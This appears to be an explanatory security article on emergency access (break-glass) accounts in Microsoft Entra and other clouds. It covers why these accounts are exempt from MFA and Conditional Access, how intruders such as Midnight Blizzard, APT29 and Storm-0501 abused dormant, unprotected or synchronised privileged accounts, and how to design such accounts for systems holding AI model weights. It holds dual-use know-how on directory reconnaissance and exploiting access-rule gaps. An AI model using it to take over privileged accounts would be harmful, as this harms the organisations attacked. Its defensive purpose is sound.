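# Emergency access ("break-glass") accounts: how state intruders exploit them, and how to design them for systems that hold AI model weights

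## What emergency access accounts are and why they are exempt from normal rules

An emergency access account, or break-glass account, is a highly privileged account that an organisation keeps in reserve in case its normal administrators cannot sign in. The term "break-glass" comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass. The organisation stores the account's credentials in a safe and normally takes them out only to check that they still work. Microsoft recommends that organisations on its cloud have two such accounts.

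Emergency access accounts have to work when everything else has failed, so they are exempt from many of the rules that protect other accounts. An intruder who takes one over is exempt from the same rules. This matters most when the account gives access to something the owner cannot get back after a theft, such as the weights of an advanced AI model, the learned numbers that make up the model.

### Tenants and their administrators

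Most large organisations now use a single identity platform, such as Microsoft's Entra ID, to hold the accounts of staff and machines and control what each can access. A failure in the platform can lock users out of their applications or administrators out of the platform itself. Emergency access accounts exist to let administrators back in, since they can then usually repair the rest.

Each organisation has its own instance of Entra, called a tenant, which Microsoft creates automatically when the organisation signs up for a cloud subscription. The tenant holds users, groups, devices and applications. An application signs in under an identity called a service principal, with its own certificate or password. Human accounts may come from outside Entra. Many companies still run an older directory on their own premises and copy its accounts into the cloud. Others federate, meaning Entra sends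 the user to a different identity provider and trusts the result.

The most powerful role in a tenant is Global Administrator. According to Microsoft's overview of roles, its holder can assign administrator roles to others and reset the password of any user, including every other administrator. The role gives no default access to resources in Azure, the Microsoft cloud where a company would keep its servers and storage, but its holder can turn on a switch that lets them control who has access to every Azure subscription in the tenant and make themselves an owner. The default therefore guards against accidents but does little to stop an intruder. Other clouds have comparable accounts. AWS, Amazon's cloud, starts each account with a root user that has complete access to all services and resources. Google Cloud has super administrators, who control an organisation's user directory and can give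 themselves rights over its cloud resources.

### How a sign-in is checked

A user signing in first proves their identity, typically with a password. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof, such as a code on a phone, or an equivalent such as a passkey. A passkey is a cryptographic credential based on the FIDO2 standard, often stored on a small hardware key, that a fake sign-in page cannot capture and reuse.

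Conditional Access is Entra's set of rules about who may sign in and under what circumstances. It applies after the user's first proof of identity and before the application opens. Microsoft's *What is Conditional Access?* describes the rules as if-then statements, such as "if a user wants to open Microsoft 365, then the user must complete MFA." A rule can depend on the user's groups, the network address, the device and the application. It can block the sign-in, allow it, or allow it on a condition, such as the use of a company-managed device. In an example from Microsoft's *Describe Azure conditional access*, an employee in a known location may get in without a second check, while the same employee in an unexpected place has to pass one.

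An administrator who writes a rule for all users can also name an exclusion group, whose members are exempt from it. Administrators usually exempt emergency accounts this way.

Many organisations are wary of standing privilege, meaning power that an account holds all the time, because anyone who steals the account gets that power too. In Microsoft Entra, Privileged Identity Management lets an organisation make an administrator's role "eligible" instead of "active". The holder can use an active role at once but must first activate an eligible one. Activation may require an MFA check, a written reason or a colleague's approval, and it expires after a preset time. An intruder who steals an eligible administrator's password has only an ordinary account until activation succeeds.

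### What locks administrators out

Each of these checks depends on something that can fail. Microsoft's guidance on emergency access accounts lists five situations where this can happen.

Federation can break. If the company's own identity provider is down, Entra still redirects users to it, and they get no further, administrators included.

Administrators may be unable to complete MFA because all their devices are unavailable or because the service those devices depend on is down. Microsoft gives the example of a cell network outage when administrators have registered only phone calls and text messages. This risk is shrinking because Microsoft (2026) is retiring its text and voice codes and moving users to passkeys, which need no phone signal. *Entra News #165* (Fernando and Fernando, 2026) gives 1 February 2027 as the end date for the codes. However, people also lose hardware keys.

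A company can also lose access when an administrator leaves. Entra blocks the deletion of a tenant's last Global Administrator account, but if that account originated in the company's on-premises directory, a routine departure process can still delete or disable it there. The company may then be unable to recover the account.

A natural disaster can take out phones and other networks together, which matters because organisations often count one as the backup for the other.

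Microsoft's 2024 version of the guidance ended the list there. The current version adds a fifth case, in which every administrator's role is eligible, activation needs approval, and there is nobody to approve it. This can happen without an outage.

Take a company with three administrators, Ana, Ben and Chloe. To avoid standing privilege, they have made themselves eligible for Global Administrator and left nobody active. Their settings require approval for each activation, but they never named any approvers. Entra therefore falls back on default approvers, who are anyone currently active as Global Administrator or as Privileged Role Administrator, the role that manages other people's roles. Nobody at the company is active in either role. When Ana asks to activate her role on Monday, Ben and Chloe cannot approve the request, because they would first need someone to approve their own activation.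 The request lapses after 24 hours, and no setting can change that limit, according to *Passkey registration campaigns are headed for an automatic mid-May–June rollout* (2026), a briefing on changes to Microsoft's documentation. Ana files a second request on Tuesday, but there is still nobody to approve it. She cannot name approvers either, because that requires the privileges she is trying to activate.

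The three administrators are locked out even though every setting works as its designer intended, because each activation needs an approver and no one can approve until their own role is active. An emergency account breaks this circular dependency because its Global Administrator role is permanently active. Whoever signs in with it is already a default approver, and can approve Ana's request or appoint proper approvers. Privileged Identity Management guards against removing the last active assignment of either role, which should make this kind of lockout rarer, but Microsoft still lists it.

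A circular dependency arises when repairing a system requires access that the broken system controls. AWS's *SEC01-BP02 Secure account root user and properties* warns customers not to store the root user's password somewhere they can open only through the same AWS account. A Conditional Access rule can also produce a circular dependency. If an administrator tries to harden the tenant by requiring a certificate from everyone, in a company where nobody has one, the rule locks out the administrator too, and only someone who can sign in can withdraw it. Microsoft does not include this among its five situations, but its *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* names over-broad rules as a cause of lockout. It also warns that an organisation with no working emergency account can lose all administrative control of its tenant and have to go through Microsoft's support service, with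 extended downtime while it waits.

### Why the exemptions are dangerous

If a rule requires a managed device and the service that verifies devices has failed, nobody can sign in with an emergency account that is subject to that rule. Microsoft therefore tells organisations to exclude these accounts from any Conditional Access rule that blocks or restricts sign-in, to keep their role permanently active, and to prevent any automatic process from expiring or removing their credentials for lack of use.

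Each of those instructions removes something that would also have stopped a thief.

| Safeguard | How it can disable the account in an emergency | What its absence gives an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| MFA through an employee's phone | The phone is lost or the network is down | If nothing replaces it, a stolen password is enough |
| Rule that demands a managed device or a known network | The device service or the network has failed | Sign-in from any machine, anywhere |
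| Time-limited activation with approval | No approver can act | Full power from the moment of sign-in |
| Sign-in through a federated provider | The provider is down | An account outside the provider's own checks |
| Automatic removal of unused accounts | The clean-up deletes the account before anyone needs it | A credential that stays valid for years |

The people who recommend emergency access accounts recognise the tension between securing them and exempting them from normal rules. *Don't Get Locked Out* (Tiffiany, 2026), a guide for nonprofits on Microsoft's community site, includes in the same list that the accounts should be highly secure and able to bypass standard access controls. Brandon Colley, a security consultant writing for Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, calls emergency access a paradox because the account has to save the organisation while remaining dormant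 and secure.

An emergency account can still have some protection at sign-in despite its exemptions. Microsoft now requires MFA even for these accounts, and a passkey meets the requirement without depending on a phone network or the company's other systems. But an ordinary administrator's account has several layers of protection, so an intruder who gets past one may still fail at the next. The emergency account's protection at sign-in depends almost entirely on a single credential, and therefore on the safe that holds it and the few people who can open the safe.

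### Three kinds of blind spot

Security staff often call such accounts a blind spot, and the phrase covers three conditions that need different remedies.

Conditional Access detects sign-ins from an exempt account but allows them because someone has configured it to do so. Emergency accounts are exempted deliberately, and removing the exemption would defeat their purpose.

An emergency access account may be absent from monitoring. Entra logs sign-ins, but unless the organisation has set up an alert for the account, staff may not learn that an intruder has used it until weeks later, if ever. Alerts do not block sign-ins, so an organisation can exempt the account from every blocking rule and still alert staff each time someone uses it.

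Reviewers may also have forgotten the account. Colley ranks lack of testing as the most common failure of emergency access: organisations create the accounts, lock the credentials away and never check them again, then discover during an outage that an account is disabled, expired or misconfigured. The same neglect can leave a former employee on the list of people allowed to open the safe where the credentials are kept.

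A well-run emergency account is exempt from normal rules but not forgotten, because staff watch it and review it regularly. An ordinary user's account may be both exempt and forgotten if somebody added it to an exclusion group to fix a problem and never removed it, even though nobody thinks of it as an emergency account.

### State intruders and model weights

A state intruder is a hacking group that works for a government or takes direction from one. Such groups vary widely in skill, and many of their break-ins start with just a stolen password. Their budgets do not depend on profit, so a government can keep a team on one target for years. It can find or buy software flaws that the vendor does not know about, break into a supplier to reach the supplier's customers, and recruit or threaten an employee. It can also use its own laws to compel a company or a person within its reach. Patience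 may be the most important advantage against an emergency account, because the account lies untouched between tests, which gives an intruder months to prepare. The credential is kept in a safe and entrusted to a handful of people, called custodians, and intelligence services were approaching people in such positions in person long before there were computers.

Model weights are unusually damaging to lose to a state intruder because the developer cannot disable a stolen copy. After most break-ins, the owner can undo some of the loss, for example by changing a stolen password or revoking a certificate, which then stops working on systems that check for revocation. Weights are files, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model without contacting the developer, as people already do with models whose weights are published. The thief can also make more copies or train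 the model further to remove its refusals. The developer cannot prevent any of this by withdrawing its own service or rotating its credentials. Stolen email can't be recovered either, but it only gives the thief information, whereas a copy of the weights can do the same work as the original. The copy will lose value as newer models appear, but an alarm raised after the last file has been stolen can help the developer investigate the theft but not prevent it.

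## How intruders find and take over accounts that the rules do not cover

Intruders often use a guessed or stolen password to enter a tenant through an ordinary employee's account, then look for a more powerful account. An emergency access account is an obvious candidate, and finding it takes little skill because every member of a tenant can read most of the directory by default.

### What an ordinary member can see

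Entra distinguishes between members, who are usually the organisation's own staff, and guests from outside. A member can list all users and their contact details, register new applications and create groups, according to Microsoft's *Analyze Azure role permissions*. Members can also look up who belongs to a group and who holds an administrator role. Guests can do less, but by default they can still see who belongs to any group that is not hidden. Much of this access is useful for everyday work, such as finding a colleague or sharing a file with a team.

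An intruder learns the most from the list of administrators. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe, the three administrators in the earlier example, have now created two emergency accounts. Their own roles are still only eligible, so usually none of the three is an active Global Administrator. An intruder who steals a salesperson's account and lists the active Global Administrators at such a time finds only the two emergency accounts. Emergency accounts therefore become easier to identify as a company removes standing privilege from its staff.

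An intruder who suspects that an account is for emergency access can confirm it from the account's name and groups. Administrators tend to give these accounts names that a colleague will recognise in a crisis, such as "breakglass01", and to put them in a group whose name mentions exclusions or emergencies. A bland name does little to hide the account, because it still has no manager, job title or department, and it shares its group with one other account just like it. A colleague tidying up the directory may also delete a disguised account because it looks like a leftover.

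An intruder who could read the Conditional Access rules would learn exactly which groups are exempt. A user needs an administrator role to read them through Microsoft's current programming interface, but security researchers have in the past read them as ordinary users through an older one, Azure AD Graph, which Microsoft has been retiring. It is uncertain whether any such route still works, so a company should assume that one does until a tester, signed in as an ordinary member, has tried to read its rules and failed. Even then, an intruder can find a gap by trial and error.

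Defenders can limit what members and guests see. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cyber security agency, publishes a model configuration for organisations that use Microsoft's cloud. The agency's *User settings* let guests read only their own directory entries and prevent ordinary users from registering applications, creating security groups or opening the Entra admin centre. The restriction on the admin centre is the weakest of these, because users can still get the same data through other tools.

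A stricter setting stops non-administrators from reading other users' information in the directory. According to *Restricting Access to User Data in Entra ID (Azure AD)* (2023), administrators can change this setting only through Microsoft's programming interface or its command-line tool. The setting does not cover other services, such as the address book in Microsoft's email system. It can also break features that look up colleagues, and Microsoft recommends it only for special circumstances. None of these limits on reading the directory helps once an intruder has an account that needs to read all of it, such as a help-desk administrator's.

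### Documents, maps and decoys

A company's own documents may describe its emergency access in more detail than the directory does. Microsoft (2026) reported in May that a group it calls Storm-2949 relied on legitimate cloud features instead of traditional malware, and reached storage accounts and key vaults, where companies keep passwords and cryptographic keys. VPNCentral's *Storm-2949 abused Microsoft Entra ID accounts to steal Microsoft 365 and Azure*, a summary of Microsoft's findings, adds that the intruders searched for privileged identities. They also searched the victims' shared files for VPN configurations and remote-access instructions, and in one case downloaded thousands of files. The same search would find an emergency procedure that names the accounts, the custodians and the location of the safe.

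A company therefore has good reason to keep that procedure out of its general file shares. Defenders can check for exposed copies by searching the company's files from an ordinary employee's account for phrases such as "break glass" and "emergency access". If the search turns up a password, the company has to change the password as well as delete the file, because someone may already have copied it.

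Intruders can use mapping tools to find indirect routes to administrator rights. One such tool, AzureHound, collects data on the users, groups, roles and applications in a Microsoft cloud, and companion software maps who can control what. For example, a help-desk worker might be able to reset the password of an engineer who manages an application with permission to assign administrator roles. The help-desk worker would not appear on any list of Global Administrators, but an intruder with that worker's account could become one in a few steps.

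The best countermeasure is for security teams to draw the map with the same tools before intruders do, and remove the links that nobody needs. For an emergency account, the links to check are those that let someone reset its password, replace its passkey or change its groups. Mapping a large tenant also produces a burst of directory requests, which defenders can spot if they have turned on logging for them.

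A decoy account can expose an intruder who is searching the directory. *SVR cyber actors adapt tactics for initial cloud access*, a February 2024 advisory from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in four other countries, recommends "canary" service accounts. These look valid, but no legitimate service uses them, so any activity on one is strong evidence of misuse. A company could also create a decoy emergency account with a tempting name, no privileges and a long random password. It may catch an intruder who searches by name, but it will not fool one who checks which accounts hold administrator roles.

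Keeping an emergency account secret can delay an intruder, but a design that depends on secrecy will eventually fail. The account needs a powerful role and a set of exemptions, and both leave traces in the directory. Several people also have to know about the account for it to be useful in an emergency. A company is better off assuming that the intruder already knows the account's name and asking what else they would need.

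### Dormant accounts

Some of the best-documented intrusions began with accounts that nobody was using. In 2021 Russian state-sponsored hackers used one to enter the network of a non-governmental organisation, according to *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Gain Network Access by Exploiting Default Multifactor Authentication*, a March 2022 advisory from CISA (the US cyber security agency) and the FBI. The organisation used Cisco's MFA service, Duo. The account had dropped out of Duo after a long period of inactivity, but nobody had disabled it in the organisation's main directory. The hackers guessed its simple, predictable password. Duo's default settings allowed a dormant account to enrol a new device, so the hackers enrolled their own and passed the MFA check.

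They then used a flaw in Windows's printing software to gain administrator privileges, and altered a server so that it could no longer contact Duo. By default, Duo's Windows software would "fail open", letting users in without the second check if it could not reach the service. The change to the server therefore effectively switched off MFA for the active accounts in that directory. The hackers collected more passwords and accessed the organisation's cloud storage and email. CISA and the FBI published their advisory ten months after the earliest activity they described, but did not report how long the intrusion went unnoticed.

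A fail-open setting, like an emergency account, exists for outages, but these hackers could cause an outage themselves. Any exemption that starts automatically when a service fails can be exploited in the same way. CISA and the FBI advised organisations to review fail-open settings and to enforce MFA for all users without exception. An organisation with a tested emergency account can follow that advice with less risk of a lockout.

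APT29, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, has exploited a similar gap in Microsoft's cloud. When an organisation first enforces MFA, most platforms let users enrol their first device the next time they sign in, according to IT World Canada's *Russian-based threat group targets Microsoft 365, says Mandiant*. Mandiant, a security company, reported in 2022 that APT29 had guessed the password of an account that had never been used. The hackers enrolled a device when prompted, which gave them access to the organisation's VPN. Mandiant's findings, which Computer Weekly also covered, included advice to restrict enrolment, for example to trusted devices or locations.

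The SVR has also used the accounts of former employees, according to NCSC. In some cases, after defenders discovered an intrusion and forced every user to reset their password, the hackers signed in to inactive accounts, followed the reset instructions and regained access. This kind of reset lets in anyone who knows the old password, and that person may well not be the rightful owner if the account has no regular user. NCSC recommends regular reviews to find and disable inactive accounts. An organisation cannot disable its emergency accounts, so after an intrusion the custodians need to replace the credentials for those accounts in person.

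### A forgotten test account at Microsoft

Even companies with large security teams have forgotten accounts. In late November 2023, the same Russian group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, broke into an old test tenant of Microsoft's own (Microsoft, 2024). The hackers used a password spray, which tries a few common passwords on many accounts. They kept the number of accounts and attempts low and routed the traffic through home internet connections, which made it hard to tell from ordinary users' traffic. They guessed the password of one account, which had no MFA.

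According to Microsoft's investigators, the hackers got from a test account to executives' email through an old test application that still had elevated access to the company's corporate systems. They took over the application, created more of their own, and used the old one to give the new ones access to mailboxes. An application signs in without a person, so it never faces an MFA prompt and can keep working after defenders close the user account that the intruder started from. The hackers copied the emails of senior leaders and of security and legal staff, at first to find out what Microsoft knew about them.

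Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after it began. Investigators found the activity in email access logs, helped by what they already knew of the group's habits. At that point Microsoft had no evidence that the hackers had reached source code or AI systems, but by March it had evidence that they had reached source code. *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* (Dissent, 2024) reproduced a company statement that the group had used information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. The emails contained secrets such as passwords, some of which customers and Microsoft had sent each other.

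The test account's tenant was set up before Microsoft made its MFA policy stricter, and nobody had deliberately exempted the account. The company believes that a team creating the same tenant today would have to use MFA. Microsoft now advises customers to audit the privileges of every user and application, especially those that are unknown or no longer in use. An emergency account will look suspicious in such an audit because it is highly privileged and unused. Reviewers need a record of who is responsible for it, or they may remove it by mistake or get used to ignoring accounts like it.

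### A Global Administrator with no person behind it

The abused account that most resembles an emergency account comes from an attack by Storm-0501, a criminal group that steals and destroys data for ransom. Microsoft described the attack in August 2025. The victim was a large company whose subsidiaries ran separate directories and tenants, with monitoring software on only some of their machines. Microsoft's description begins when the intruders already had full control of one on-premises directory.

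From there they took over a server that copied accounts into Entra, and used its synchronisation account to map the tenant with AzureHound. They tried to sign in as several privileged users, apparently with the right passwords, but MFA and Conditional Access blocked them, so they moved through the network to another synchronisation server and mapped a second tenant. There they found a Global Administrator account that did not belong to a person, came from the on-premises directory and had no MFA method.

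Because the account came from the on-premises directory, the intruders could reset its password there, and the server copied the new password to the cloud. Entra then prompted them to register an MFA method, and they registered their own. A Conditional Access rule still let people open the Azure portal only from a device registered both on premises and in Entra, so the intruders tried one company machine after another until they found a server that qualified.

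They first secured a way back in by making the tenant trust an identity provider they controlled. They then used the Global Administrator's switch to take control of access to the company's Azure subscriptions and made themselves owners of all of them. As owners, they made previously private storage accounts reachable from the internet and copied out the data. They then deleted the originals and the backups, and removed several of the locks and rules that protected some of the storage from deletion. Finally, they used a compromised account to send a ransom demand over Microsoft Teams. Microsoft did not say how long the intrusion took to detect.

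An emergency account set up as Microsoft recommends would have resisted two of these steps. It would exist only in the cloud, so no on-premises server could change its password, and it would already have a passkey, so an intruder with the password could not simply register a first MFA method. But the device rule would not have applied to it. That rule made several of Storm-0501's sign-ins fail, and each failure gave defenders a chance to notice the attack. The case also matters to any company that keeps model weights in cloud storage, because the stolen account only had to grant itself access to the data.

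Microsoft has since restricted what synchronisation accounts can do, and it recommends allowing them to sign in only from known network addresses. The underlying problem is common. Microsoft's incident responders often work for organisations that have lost control of their Entra tenants through misconfiguration, administrative oversight and other causes.

### The attack on Stryker

An intruder with enough privileges can create a new administrator account instead of finding an old one. This may have happened in March 2026 at Stryker, an American medical technology company. Stryker told regulators that on 11 March it identified an attack that had disrupted its Microsoft systems worldwide. The attackers wiped data from thousands of devices. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the attack also interrupted manufacturing, ordering and shipping, and materially affected the company's earnings for the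 quarter.

The evidence of state involvement is strong. A group calling itself Handala claimed the attack on its website. The US Justice Department seized the site and announced that Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security had used it to claim credit for an attack on an American medical technology company. The department did not name the company but gave the date as 11 March. SecurityWeek names Stryker as Handala's best-known target and reports that security researchers widely regard Handala as a cover for an Iranian state group.

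How the attackers wiped the devices is less clear. Early reports said they used Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company phones and computers, which can remotely erase a lost or stolen device. In response to the attack, CISA (2026) urged organisations to secure such software against misuse. However, *What the Stryker cyberattack teaches us* (Pomaranski and Human, 2026) noted in June that the use of Intune for the wipes was still unconfirmed.

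Stryker has also changed its description of the incident. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) at first reported no malware, then on 23 March disclosed a malicious file that had let the intruder run commands and hide their activity. The company's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed the same day, added that the disruption had not been limited to its Microsoft systems.

*Identity Under Siege* (Oza, 2026), an analysis published by the backup company Rubrik, describes an attack on a company that Oza does not name, but the timing and description fit Stryker. The intruders probably started with a password that malware had stolen from someone's computer and that criminals had then traded. They reportedly took over an Intune administrator's account and created a new Global Administrator account, though Oza does not explain how they got from one to the other. They then used Intune to wipe tens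 of thousands of devices. Privileged roles at the company were permanently active, and one administrator could apparently order a mass wipe without anyone else's approval.

The intruders also got into the company's backup system through an account without MFA and tried to delete the backups of about 20 critical machines. The system required a second person to approve any deletion, and the attempt failed. Rubrik sells this approval feature and has an interest in praising it, but the intruders did destroy data where one account was enough. CISA also recommends requiring a second administrator's approval to wipe devices or change roles.

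Stryker's March statements did not give the date of the first break-in, so the time to detection is unknown. If Oza's account is right, guarding the existing emergency accounts would not have been enough. A company also needs to know how many Global Administrators it should have, and to investigate immediately when anyone is added to that role or to an exclusion group.

### What mass password guessing finds

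In a June 2026 campaign, attackers found accounts outside the rules, apparently without studying their victims. The security company Huntress counted more than 81 million sign-in attempts against its customers between 12 and 26 June (*No (Bad) CAP*, 2026). The attackers compromised at least 78 accounts at 64 organisations, or about one account per million attempts. They seem to have used passwords that were exposed in old leaks and that the owners had never changed.

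Many of the victims believed that MFA protected them. On 22 June, the worst day, the attackers got into 30 accounts at 23 businesses, of which 15 had a Conditional Access rule requiring MFA. The attackers were signing in to Azure's command-line tool by an outdated method that submits the password directly and never shows an MFA prompt. Properly configured rules can block this, but those at the 15 businesses had gaps:

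- Some required MFA only for particular applications, and the command-line tool was not among them.
- Some applied only to certain groups of users, such as administrators.
- Several exempted sign-ins from trusted locations, and the attackers' network address had wrongly been listed as American.
- Two were in a trial mode, in which Entra records what a rule would have done but does not enforce it.

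Huntress did not identify the attackers. Their traffic came through a hosting company with addresses in Hong Kong, Wuhan and New York, which is weak evidence of who its customer was. The hosting company suspended that customer after Huntress complained, but the attacks resumed from other providers. By mid-July there were again about 1.5 million attempts a day. Huntress caught some of the break-ins because the sign-ins came from unusual places, but it did not report how long detection usually took.

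The tenants that faced the most guesses suffered the fewest compromises, so the number of attempts was a poor measure of danger. Huntress advises defenders to prioritize attempts that used the correct password. An emergency account with a long, random, unique password should be safe from a campaign that relies on old leaks. Ordinary accounts in the same tenant may not be, and an intruder who gets into any of them can read the directory.

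The campaign's reliance on leaked credentials also suggests a use for a decoy account. If the account's name is hard to guess and has never appeared outside the tenant, anyone who tries to sign in to it has probably seen the directory.

### Whether a state has taken a designated emergency account

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a state intruder taking over an emergency account. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because published reports often leave out what a stolen account was for. Mandiant reported that APT29 had obtained a Global Administrator account at one organisation, and Microsoft described the one taken by Storm-0501 only as a "non-human" identity. Either could have been an emergency account, though nothing in the reports suggests it. Organisations also have little reason to announce that they lost their most trusted account.

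Innocent explanations are also possible. A tenant may have thousands of accounts and only two for emergencies, so an intruder will often find another weak account first. Well-kept emergency accounts may also be hard to steal.

The known cases are still relevant because the accounts in them shared many properties with emergency accounts. Some of these properties are unavoidable in an emergency account, and the rest result from poor setup.

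| Property of the abused account | Where intruders exploited it | Does an emergency account share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody used it for long periods | The non-governmental organisation; APT29's dormant accounts | Yes, between tests |
| It was a permanent Global Administrator | Storm-0501 | Yes, by design |
| An access rule did not cover it | June 2026 campaign | Yes, by design |
| It had no everyday user to notice misuse | Microsoft's test account; Storm-0501 | Yes, so an alert has to do this job |
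| It had no MFA method, or a stranger could enrol one | The non-governmental organisation; APT29; Microsoft's test account; Storm-0501 | Not if it already has a passkey and nobody else can add one |
| Its password was guessable or had leaked | The non-governmental organisation; APT29; Microsoft's test account; June 2026 campaign | Not if the password is long, random and unique |
| An on-premises system could change its password | Storm-0501 | Not if the account exists only in the cloud |

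In every case where it is well established how the intruders got in, they relied on at least one of the last three weaknesses, all of which an organisation can avoid. To take over an emergency account without these weaknesses, a state intruder would have to steal the passkey, win over or deceive a custodian, or gain enough privileges elsewhere in the tenant to change the account's credentials. The public cases offer little evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

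## Choosing the accounts and deciding which rules to exempt them from

Most of the weaknesses that intruders exploited in the known cases, such as a missing MFA method or a password that an on-premises server could change, had existed since the account was set up. They are easy to avoid. Deciding which rules to exempt an emergency account from is harder, because any exemption that might let a locked-out administrator back in might also help an intruder.

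### Setting up the accounts

Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts, so that a company still has one if an administrator disables the other by mistake or forgets to exempt it from a new rule. Registering two hardware keys to each account also protects against losing a key. *How to Securely Manage Your Emergency Accounts in Microsoft Azure*, by the security company Truesec, recommends two accounts and two keys, with both keys registered to both accounts and stored in different places. A thief with one key and its PIN could then open both accounts, but each is a Global Administrator, so the second adds little to the first. A third or fourth account would mostly give the company more to guard.

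The accounts should exist only in the cloud and use the "onmicrosoft.com" domain that Microsoft gives every tenant. Most companies add their own domain and may federate it, so an account on that domain could depend on an outside identity provider. Synchronising the account from an on-premises directory is worse, because anyone who controls that directory can change the account's password, as Storm-0501 did. Microsoft also advises companies to keep emergency access to on-premises systems separate from that to the cloud, so that neither depends on the other.

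Microsoft mainly recommends a shared account that belongs to no particular employee. Several administrators can get its credentials, and it isn't tied to anyone's personal phone, so it still works after any one of them leaves. But the sign-in log shows only that someone used the account, so the company has to work out who it was from other evidence, such as a record of who opened the safe.

Microsoft also accepts personal emergency accounts, one for each administrator. These make it clear who acted, and they suit a company whose administrators live far apart and cannot all get to a safe. But the company then has more permanently powerful accounts, and somebody has to remove each one when its owner leaves. A company worried about state intruders is probably better off with shared accounts, because personal ones let an intruder pick whichever administrator is easiest to rob, deceive or recruit.

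The account's Global Administrator role should be permanently active, so that using it doesn't depend on an approval that nobody can give, as happened when Ana, Ben and Chloe could not approve one another. The account needs this broad role because the company does not know in advance what will break, and a narrower role chosen for one kind of lockout may be useless in another. The drawback is that a thief could do more damage with it. Someone who can only edit Conditional Access rules, for instance, can withdraw a faulty rule but cannot directly appoint a new Global Administrator.

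Microsoft also tells organisations to give emergency accounts a sign-in method that their administrators do not use every day, so that one failure does not lock out both the everyday and the emergency accounts. In its example, administrators normally use a phone app and the emergency accounts have hardware keys. This advice is getting harder to follow because more and more administrators will use passkeys daily. Microsoft began making passkeys the default in Entra on 1 September 2026, according to Fernando and Fernando.

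One way to keep the methods different is to give the emergency accounts certificates. Microsoft suggests this only for organisations that already have the systems to issue and check them. Certificates also have to be renewed before they expire, and Microsoft warns against emergency credentials that can lapse. The alternative is to use passkeys for both purposes but store the daily ones on phones or laptops and the emergency ones on hardware keys. That protects against a lost phone or a faulty operating system update, but not against a mistake in the tenant's passkey settings. For example, an administrator who restricts the tenant to approved key models may lock out the older model in the safe.

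### What an exclusion removes

At each sign-in, Entra applies every active Conditional Access rule that matches, and the user has to satisfy all of them. If any rule blocks access, the sign-in fails. If a rule both includes and excludes the same user, the rule doesn't apply to that user.

No rule can let in a user whom another rule blocks. Fernando (2026), in *Conditional Access Gaps and the App Back Door, with Brandon Colley*, traces many gaps to administrators who read the rules like those of a firewall, where an "allow" is final. An administrator therefore cannot admit the emergency accounts with a single rule, and has to exclude them from every rule that could block them.

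Suppose Ana has excluded the emergency accounts from all eleven of her company's rules. Ben then writes a twelfth, which requires every user to have a company-managed device, and forgets to exclude the emergency accounts. His rule now applies to them, and the company may not find out until the next test or outage.

Microsoft tries to prevent this mistake. Its template for a rule requiring administrators to use a passkey or similarly strong method includes a step for excluding emergency accounts. Microsoft (2026) has also released a preview of an AI agent that recommends a similar rule with the same exclusion. Both the template and the agent start the rule in report-only mode, which blocks nobody. Microsoft (2026) explained in October that another new feature, policy plans, lets administrators define the users for several rules in one place. That should leave fewer places to forget an exclusion,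 though a mistake in a plan would affect all its rules.

Excluding an account from a Conditional Access rule removes only that rule's checks. Whoever uses the account must still authenticate, and other Entra features can still interfere. For example, a campaign that prompts users to set up the Microsoft Authenticator phone app may reach an account that is exempt from every Conditional Access rule. A custodian who accepts the prompt during a test would tie the emergency account to their own phone.

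The exclusions also limit what the company can enforce. Microsoft wants custodians to use a designated secure workstation when they sign in with an emergency account. But if the account is exempt from device rules, Entra will accept a sign-in from any computer, and the company has to rely on the custodians to follow the procedure.

### Mandatory MFA and the end of the password in the safe

For years, many organisations protected an emergency account with only a very long password. They excluded the account from their MFA rules and locked the printed password in a safe or split it between two. Truesec found that this was the typical setup. It was cheap and did not depend on a phone or a hardware key.

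Microsoft ended the practice of exempting emergency accounts from MFA by building an MFA requirement into its own services. The requirement is separate from Conditional Access, so Conditional Access exclusions do not lift it. JLaw (2024) asked on Microsoft's forum, in *Mandatory MFA for break-glass account vs Conditional Access policies*, how the requirement fitted with the advice to exclude emergency accounts. A Microsoft moderator replied that the exclusion was still worthwhile because it protects against a faulty blocking rule, but that the portals would require MFA anyway.

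Microsoft introduced the requirement in stages:

| Enforcement began | Services | What requires MFA |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Azure portal, Entra admin centre, Intune admin centre | Any operation, including reading |
| February 2025 | Microsoft 365 admin centre | Signing in |
| October 2025 | Azure's command-line tools, mobile app and programming interfaces | Creating, changing or deleting resources, but not reading them |

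Each stage reached tenants gradually. Microsoft finished the rollout for the Azure portal in March 2025, according to its *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication*. Customers with complex systems could postpone the portal requirement until 30 September 2025 and the requirement for command-line tools and programming interfaces until 1 July 2026. Microsoft's support staff can still lift the later requirement temporarily, but only if a Global Administrator asks. A company whose only working Global Administrator has no MFA method may be unable to prove that it is entitled to ask, so it should not count on this option.

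The requirement applies to every user account, including those in test tenants, and customers cannot opt out. It does not apply to service principals or to the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for the US government and some other customers.

Some administrators disliked the change. One reader of Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Mandatory MFA Requirement for Access to Azure Sites and Tools* (2024) objected that a hardware key can get lost or break, which adds a risk to an account meant to bypass such obstacles. The objection is partly right, but a spare key removes most of that risk, and a password alone no longer opens the portals where an administrator would make most repairs.

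Others kept the password as a fallback. In *MFA required vs. break glass account*, a thread ChristopherHerms-9443 (2024) started on Microsoft's forum to ask what to do about an emergency account, another administrator said their organisation had registered several hardware keys but also kept a long passphrase, stored in separate parts. It tested both every 90 days. In October 2024 the passphrase alone still opened the Azure and Entra portals, because MFA enforcement had not yet reached the organisation's tenant.

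### What a leftover password still opens

An emergency access account usually has a password even if the organisation never intends to use it, because Entra sets one when an administrator creates the user. Whether this matters depends on what someone can access with the password alone.

According to Microsoft's documentation in May 2026, mandatory MFA generally did not cover applications outside the listed services or Microsoft Graph, the programming interface through which software manages a tenant's users, groups and roles. Users could also sign in to Azure's command-line tool and read information about resources without MFA, which they needed only to make changes. This may help explain how the attackers in the June 2026 campaign that Huntress described signed in to that tool with passwords alone.

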